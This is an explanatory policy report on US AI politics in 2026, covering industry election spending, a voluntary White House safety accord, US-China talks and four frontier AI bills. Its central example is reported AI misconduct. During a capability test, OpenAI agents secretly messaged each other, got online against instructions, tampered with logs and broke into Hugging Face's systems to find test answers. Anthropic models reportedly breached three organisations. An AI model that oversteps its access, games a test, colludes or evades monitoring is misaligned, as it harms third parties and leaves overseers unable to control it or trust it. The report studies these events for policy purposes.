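The primary also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised supporters of AI safety. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected. In October the network's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

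#### Why safe seats say little

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won. Many ran in safe seats, where one party is almost certain to win, and a group can achieve a similar record simply by backing likely winners. For example, a hypothetical group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance can expect 0.95 × 40 + 0.5 × 8 = 42 victories, even if its advertising changes no votes.

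In late October Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Money can matter more in the primary for a safe seat, because the winner usually goes on to win the seat. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, narrowly won such a primary, but the result does not show whether she would have won without outside money.

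Leading the Future lost the competitive general election it spent the most on. It spent more than $4 million ($4.8 million by Stan's count) supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, normally a safe Republican state. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First had a lower success rate than Leading the Future, but the two networks chose different races, so this is not evidence that its money was less effective.

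#### What the money may buy

A winning candidate may not vote as donors hope. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, whom it also supported, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to the network's position. Donors may mainly want a sympathetic hearing when Congress drafts a bill, and donating to someone who was going to win anyway can help secure one.

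Neither network is independent of the AI industry, and people who profit from building AI paid for much of the election debate over how to regulate it. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, Brockman is president of OpenAI, and Amodei runs Anthropic. Anthropic could benefit from rules that impose costs on less cautious competitors, and OpenAI could benefit from avoiding new rules. These interests do not make either side's arguments wrong.

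Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a procedure for delaying a vote. Leading the Future can therefore usually keep federal safety rules weak with the support of 41 senators, while Public First needs 60 to pass strict ones. But the filibuster also protects state laws, because Leading the Future would normally need 60 votes to override them. The Congress elected in November does not take office until January 2027, so it has not yet voted on either issue.

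## The incidents of 2026 and the voluntary White House accord

While the AI industry was spending on the 2026 elections, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. By mid-September the heads of both companies were saying development should slow down. At the end of that month the Trump administration and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls.

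### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case occurred in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI had given the models weaker safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that the company used only internally. The dates below come from that account, except the date Hugging Face cut off the agents, which comes from the writer Dubach.

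| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on OpenAI's internal systems |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents cause an outage; OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
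| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. When Hugging Face went public, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose model it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's alert, about activity on its own network, came six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents.

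Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. The staff who handled the July outage did not know about the messages another team had seen in May, so they repaired the system and let the tests continue.

The agents do not seem to have been trying to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) explained that they were searching its datasets for answers that would let them pass. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. They kept going for days without improving their scores. At least one agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but went on considering it. The agents obtained some private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. Their apparent lack of malice offers little reassurance, because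 a developer cannot prevent such behaviour just by keeping its models away from criminals.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The portal belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government received notice only after a delay.

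### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

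They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and that some had tried to tamper with logs. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, adds in a summary of the findings that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warnings in May and June and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own network, which continued until 19 July. The investigators could therefore say a good deal about how the agents behaved during the attack but much less about why the company failed to stop them.

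METR wants future investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. American air-accident investigators can demand records from an airline after a crash, but METR had to rely on what OpenAI agreed to show it.

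### Developers call for a slower pace

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", isolated the model responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced systems. On 9 September, Reuters reported that the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules. This went further than the voluntary partnership it had proposed to the White House in 2025. But a national law could also override state laws, an outcome OpenAI had wanted for more than a year, so its call did not necessarily mean it would accept rules stricter than California's.

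Three days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. A letter from AI company employees had a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's idea, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

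Altman's support was a marked change from May 2025, when he had asked the Senate for regulation that would not slow his company down. The commitments were narrower than the statements. Anthropic promised to take the first of Amodei's three steps on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators can report on a company's work, but they do not slow development unless someone acts on their findings.

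### How coordinated slowing would work

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months and sees models during training, whereas an ordinary outside tester usually receives a finished model shortly before release. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the agents' messages and asked whether it was safe to continue. Embedded evaluators could also confirm that a company had paused a training run, which competitors would want to know before pausing their own. They would need broad access and the right to report problems outside the company, because a developer that can dismiss them or limit what they see can make their work worthless.

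#### Agreement among competitors

The next step would be an agreement on what to delay and for how long. Developers might agree not to train a model above a certain size until it had passed specified tests, or to leave a minimum period between major releases.

Such an agreement could break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products looks much like one. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Companies that lose an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

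Antitrust law leaves companies more room to share safety research, and it generally allows them to lobby together for a law. Congress could also exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law or set the pace of AI development itself. Setting the pace by statute would be better, because it would bind developers that refuse to join an agreement and let elected officials, rather than competitors, decide how fast the industry may go.

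#### Verification between countries

An international slowdown would require each government to check that the others were complying. Computing power is the easiest thing to check because training an advanced model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. For example, an agreement might prohibit training runs above 10^26 operations. A country secretly using 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% efficiency, would reach that limit in 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If each chip and its cooling needed 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw 140 megawatts, and inspectors could probably detect it from power connections, satellite images or chip sales.

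With 10,000 chips, the same training would take more than nine months but need only 14 megawatts, so it would be easier to hide among ordinary data centres. Better algorithms and distillation would also reduce the computing power required. Inspectors would therefore need to check what known data centres were doing as well as look for hidden ones, and governments would worry that these inspections could expose military or commercial secrets.

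Verification only has to detect cheating before the cheater gains more of an advantage than the other side can tolerate. If inspectors usually needed ten months to find a secret project, a country with a seven-month lead would have good reason to refuse the agreement.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

The companies calling for a slower pace could profit from it. A developer that earns $1 billion a month from the best model on the market benefits from every month that competitors are barred from releasing a better one. Like licences, evaluators and audits would also burden small companies most.

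How much incumbents would gain depends on what the agreement restricts. A freeze on all training would preserve the current ranking of companies, while a limit on only the most powerful models would hurt the leaders by letting smaller competitors catch up. The leaders have also invested heavily in data centres and need growing sales to pay for them. The possible benefit to incumbents is therefore a strong argument against letting them write the terms, but it is little help in judging whether the danger justifies slowing down.

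A slowdown could also delay the danger without reducing it. If developers kept buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, they might make a sudden jump in capability when it ended. The extra time would help only if developers used it to improve safeguards, and evaluators would also have to check that they did.

The Trump administration's main objection is that China might take the lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made a related point about negotiations, saying that China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up. A country in that position may see a pause as a way to keep it in second place, though it might welcome one that applied only to the leader.

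### The accord of 29 September

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the White House commitments of 2023, so in this respect the new accord covers less of the industry.

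The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how well it does what its developer intends, during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber security and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
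2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. Because it applies during training, it also covers models a company never releases, whereas the 2023 commitments mostly concerned products. The board committee is also a useful addition. At OpenAI, the people who saw the first warnings were on different teams from those who could have stopped the tests, and a committee that received regular reports might have brought the information together.

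The accord leaves out most of what would make these controls enforceable. The four layers do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings, tell the government about an incident or hold back a model that fails an assessment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on its own approach. No authority can fine a signatory for breaking its commitments, and a company can presumably withdraw at any time, although Trump called the accord "morally binding".

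The accord may still acquire some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If someone harmed by an AI agent sued a developer for negligence, a court might ask why the developer had no external auditor when its largest competitors had promised to hire one. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

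### The case for self-policing

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the administration's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to AP, Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and the American stock market, and he has encouraged what he calls self-policing. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

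The practical argument for this approach is speed. Companies can introduce controls within weeks and change a safeguard as soon as a model finds a way around it, whereas Congress had not passed a frontier safety law in more than three years of debate.

OpenAI had security staff, monitoring and a published safety framework, but its agents still communicated without permission for weeks and attacked another company. This shows the limits of relying on internal controls and is a good argument for the accord's external auditor. However, the developer chooses and pays that auditor, a weakness the accord shares with the Illinois audit law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that oversight was becoming harder as models became more powerful. If she is right, informal arrangements will become less adequate even if companies keep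 their promises.

### What has happened since

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counted from 15 October, that period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models.

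The signatories met the task force on 3 December and set deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for introducing the internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
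| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee | 31 January 2027, as an aim |

These dates make the accord easier to check than a promise without a deadline, but they mostly concern setting up the controls, so a company could meet all four and still have weak safeguards. The order is also awkward, because an auditor hired in December might begin work a month before minimum standards existed. None of the deadlines had passed when the companies met, so it was too early to say whether they would keep their promises.

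### Talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, the leaders added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are nearly identical, except that the Chinese text refers to AI and the American one to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the same technology. Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions inspections or limits on training.

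Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them.

The leaders' latest meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

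The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement at least weakens the claim that competition with China makes any shared restraint impossible, but it does not yet show that either government would accept inspections of its data centres.

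The incident channel is more concrete, but the governments still have to decide when to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to cover accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a lower threshold, under which an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country could trigger an alert. He told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot warn another about an incident its developers have not disclosed. Even a strict reporting rule would not have produced an immediate warning in July, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in.

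## The bills before Congress at the end of 2026, tested on one incident

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would provide for audits, incident reports and emergency orders, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the means to shut down their systems. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. None of the four proposals had become law by early December.

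| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties also depend on revenue and spending | Very large models, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Systems that needed over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development until a new agency exists |
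| Who verifies | Auditors, plus government-licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Homeland Security, after it has issued an order | No verifier in Crowell & Moring's summary |
| Who can order a stop | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The homeland security secretary | Congress, through the statute itself |
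| Proof required | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, near-term risk of severe harm from one of three causes | A "covered incident" has already occurred | For the ban, that a system meets the definition; for the pause, none |
| State law | Overrides state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects | No general override | No override in Crowell & Moring's summary |

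The Hugging Face break-in is a hard test for all of these laws and bills because most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had never released, the company noticed late, and the damage was modest. The comparison assumes that each law or bill was fully in force by May 2026, and that OpenAI and its models were large enough to be covered.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the bill. The release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office included a statement calling the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty:

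- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- If the company also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years, it must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that it does.
- If its revenue exceeded $5 billion and its AI spending reached $10 billion over those three years, a licensed verifier must also judge whether its precautions are good enough.

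A laboratory with billions from investors but almost no sales would have only the first set of duties, because the higher levels require both revenue and spending. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies from officials who want to expand the law, but it would also stop those officials from extending the law to a dangerous model that needed less computing power.

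The verifiers would do more than the auditors in Illinois, who check whether a company follows a framework that may be weak. The verifiers would see unredacted records, including those on models the company uses only internally, and report at least every six months. The developer and the under secretary would receive each report at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have to respond to every recommendation, but the bill itself sets no penalty for declining one. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

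Verifiers would accept a model's precautions if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose a model has $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion, so the model passes. It passes even if the developer skipped a $100 million safeguard that would have halved the risk and cut the expected loss by $5 billion. The duty of reasonable care in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have raised the question of why the developer had not bought the safeguard.

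#### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and must come from a listed cause, such as an autonomous cyber attack or a model's escape from control.

In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without notice if there was no time to give it. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the secretary made a full written finding and issued a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Orders would normally cover later models trained largely on the stopped model's outputs, so a developer could not evade an order through distillation. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million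 a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This power is open to abuse. The commerce secretary answers to the president and could use an order to punish a company that had offended the White House. Until the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. However, the developer can demand a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days and justify the order with "adequate evidence". Congress must receive a copy within three days.

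The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Earlier in 2026, the administration limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by asking for time to assess it. An order with written reasons and a deadline is easier to contest than an informal request.

#### The break-in under the FRONTIER Act

A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and there is no exception for tests. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 23 July, two days after the incident became public.

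However, the bill does not define loss of control. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents' messages and their forbidden internet access. If that was already a loss of control, the report was due around the end of May, and the government would have known almost six weeks before the attack. An order issued after 20 July could have done little more than confine a model that OpenAI itself isolated.

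It is also uncertain whether the secretary could have issued an order. The agents took some private data and credentials, which is far less than $1 billion of damage. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the harm is some way off. A secretary could argue that agents able to enter Hugging Face might next enter a power company. OpenAI could reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless.

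The bill sets a maximum fine of $1 million for each day that a developer breaks a duty, for example by reporting late or by not following its own framework. It sets no fine for the break-in itself. If OpenAI's report had been due on 31 May and had arrived on 21 July, 51 days late, the maximum fine would have been $51 million. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

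#### The override of state law

The July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. These are the main subjects of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. State protections for whistleblowers would probably survive too, which matters because the bill has none of its own.

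The July version of Obernolte and Trahan's proposal would permanently override a narrower set of state laws than their June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the June override would have lasted three years and covered state laws on AI model development generally, including a California rule that developers summarise their training data. Opponents of the June draft included 203 state legislators from 42 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

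On paper the public would gain from this exchange. Compared with California's law, the federal bill has faster incident reports, compulsory audits and a power to stop a model. But a reluctant administration might write weak rules and enforce them gently, and states could no longer make up for it. To reduce that risk, the bill lets state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue for the federal penalties. However, a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority over theirs, so the federal government could bring a case and settle it for a small penalty.

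On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave stronger ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable ones.

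Someone would have to decide which law protects people better. Suppose a state gave developers 15 days to report an incident but could fine them $10 million for being late. The federal rule sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but its maximum fine of $1 million a day would total less for a delay of under ten days. Comparing the laws one provision at a time would avoid some disputes, though companies would then have to follow the strictest parts of several laws.

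That is close to the patchwork that the industry wants to end. Its trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little indication of what the three frontier laws cost. Keith reports that at a debate on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress instead achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to add their own.

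### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft covers any developer that exceeds either a revenue or a spending threshold, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would have all the duties. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered evaluators would review each company regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds.

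The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, but this bill lists fewer causes. Baker Botts names biological weapons, cyber attacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. A model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would apparently not qualify, though the FRONTIER Act covers that case. The Commerce Department would also need to persuade a federal judge in Washington before the model had to stop, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

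The break-in was the right kind of incident, since the agents had escaped control and carried out a cyber attack, but its small scale is a problem. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This does not settle the matter, because the test concerns foreseeable harm, but a judge would want to know why a modest theft of data made a disaster foreseeable.

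Going to court first may also take too long. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days, and the department would have needed evidence that only OpenAI held. But judges can issue emergency orders within hours, and their involvement would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. Congress could let the secretary stop a model at once, with the order lapsing after a few days unless a judge confirmed it.

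Anthropic would be subject to the law it has drafted, and its models breached three organisations in tests. Neither fact is a reason to reject the draft, but legislators should ask why it omits chemical weapons and why it lets no other agency act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. The bill applies only to companies that offer their systems through a hosted service or a similar connection, so a company that only publishes its model's weights would not be covered.

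The cost threshold also has a weakness, because equally capable models could fall below it as chips become cheaper. A model that needs $120 million of computing today might need $80 million in two years, which is under the $100 million line. The Department of Homeland Security could correct for this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), said the bill would allow the department to order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is more restrictive, because the secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. But an incident can be covered even if it hurts no one, such as when a model interferes with an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitoring system or pursues a goal its developer did not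 intend. Unintended conduct also counts if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the bill had to pass that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Yet the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI could also argue that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, whereas most of the activity came from an internal model. The printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed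 the attack, which may explain why it does not deal with an escape from a test.

If the bill did apply, OpenAI would have had 15 days from 20 July, until 4 August, to report. The maximum penalties are $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force meanwhile.

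There is a good reason to exclude tests, because developers look for dangerous behaviour by provoking it and might look less carefully if it led to a federal report every time they found it. Congress could keep that benefit by ending the exclusion as soon as a model affects a system outside the test.

A sudden shutdown could do harm if hospitals or banks depended on the model. The bill therefore directs the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps are useful only if the developer has prepared them, so the duty to maintain the equipment may do more good than the power to give the order.

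### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI's risks. Developers are now free to continue while Congress delays, but under this bill they would stay paused until the agency was created, which would give them a strong reason to help Congress set it up. Opponents of AI might block the agency to prolong the pause.

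The bill defines superintelligence by dangerous abilities, as Alex Sobel's bill in Britain does. Crowell & Moring lists three of its criteria:

- the ability to accelerate AI research and development;
- the capacity to enter secured digital or physical systems without authorisation;
- the ability to continue operating when a person tries to shut it down.

What the bill would ban depends on whether a system must meet one of these criteria or all of them. If one is enough, an ordinary coding assistant could count as superintelligence because it helps researchers work faster. OpenAI's agents met the second criterion when they entered Hugging Face's systems, but a tool that security teams use to find weaknesses in their own systems would meet it too. If a system must meet all of them, a developer could stay outside the definition by building a reliable off switch. That would be an improvement,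 but the model might still help someone make a weapon. Officials would also have to test for these abilities in models that can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

Banning an activity may be easier to enforce than banning an ability. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain guardrails are in place, but that wording still refers to what a model can do. A law could instead, for example, bar companies from letting AI systems design and run training experiments without human approval, an activity that would leave records inspectors could check. The shift from helping researchers to replacing them would still be gradual.

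The ban on release would have made no difference to the break-in, because OpenAI had not released the model responsible. The pause might have prevented the break-in if it had begun before OpenAI trained the model. The pause is the only one of the four proposals that does not depend on somebody noticing a warning in time.

The most serious objection is that the United States would lose ground to China, where developers would continue while American ones waited. Supporters can reply that the pause would end once the agency existed. That reply is much stronger for a short pause during which Washington negotiates with Beijing than for one that lasts years.

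### The answers side by side

An asterisk marks an answer that depends on interpretation of the text or the facts. Deadlines count from 20 July unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Law or bill | Would it have applied? | Who would have been told, and by when? | Could anyone have ordered a stop? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, as a loss of control* | Under secretary of commerce, by 23 July, or around the end of May if the first warnings counted* | Commerce secretary, if the risk was catastrophic and imminent* | $1 million a day for breaking a duty; $10 million a day for defying an order |
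| Anthropic's draft | Yes, as a major incident* | Commerce Department; Baker Botts gives no deadline for developers | A judge, if severe harm was foreseeable in the near term* | None given by Baker Botts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only if the exclusion for tests ended when the agents got out, and internal models count* | Homeland Security, by 4 August* | Homeland security secretary, on the same conditions* | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order |
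| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The pause, if it covered this model; not the ban on release* | No reporting duty in Crowell & Moring's summary | The statute would already have paused development* | None given by Crowell & Moring |
| California SB 53 | Doubtful, since nobody was hurt* | State emergency services office, by 4 August* | No | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Disputed, because the model was unreleased and in testing* | AI Office, without undue delay* | The Commission could have restricted access to the European market, but not use elsewhere* | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

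Every deadline counted from 20 July falls after the attack ended, so an earlier trigger would have helped more than a shorter deadline. Congress could, for example, make developers report any agent that gets online against instructions, even if nothing else happens. Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and may move in this direction.

Hugging Face would also want compensation, which none of the six provides. Two other proposals, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

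### Deciding how much proof to require

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft allow a model to be stopped before any harm occurs, while the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident first. Waiting for an incident reduces false alarms, but the first incident might be the catastrophe. If stopping a model for a month costs its developer and customers D, and a disaster would do harm H, the stop is worthwhile when the probability that it prevents the disaster exceeds D/H. If D is $500 million, that threshold is 50% for a $1 billion disaster and 0.05% for a $1 trillion one.

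The secretary or judge should therefore need much less certainty when the possible harm is much greater. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the summary of Anthropic's draft contains such a sliding scale. The FRONTIER Act comes closer because its definition of acceptable precautions accounts for both the probability and the size of a disaster. Congress could apply the same reasoning to emergency orders.

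To prevent incidents like the one in July, a law also has to cover internal models. The FRONTIER Act does this most clearly. Verifiers would examine a company's internal use, large developers would normally send the under secretary a summary of the risks every three months, and emergency orders could cover models that have not been released to customers. Developers can fairly object that these records would reveal their most valuable research. The bill offers some protection against leaks by letting developers impose security rules on auditors, including a ban on copying documents.

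### Who pays the auditors

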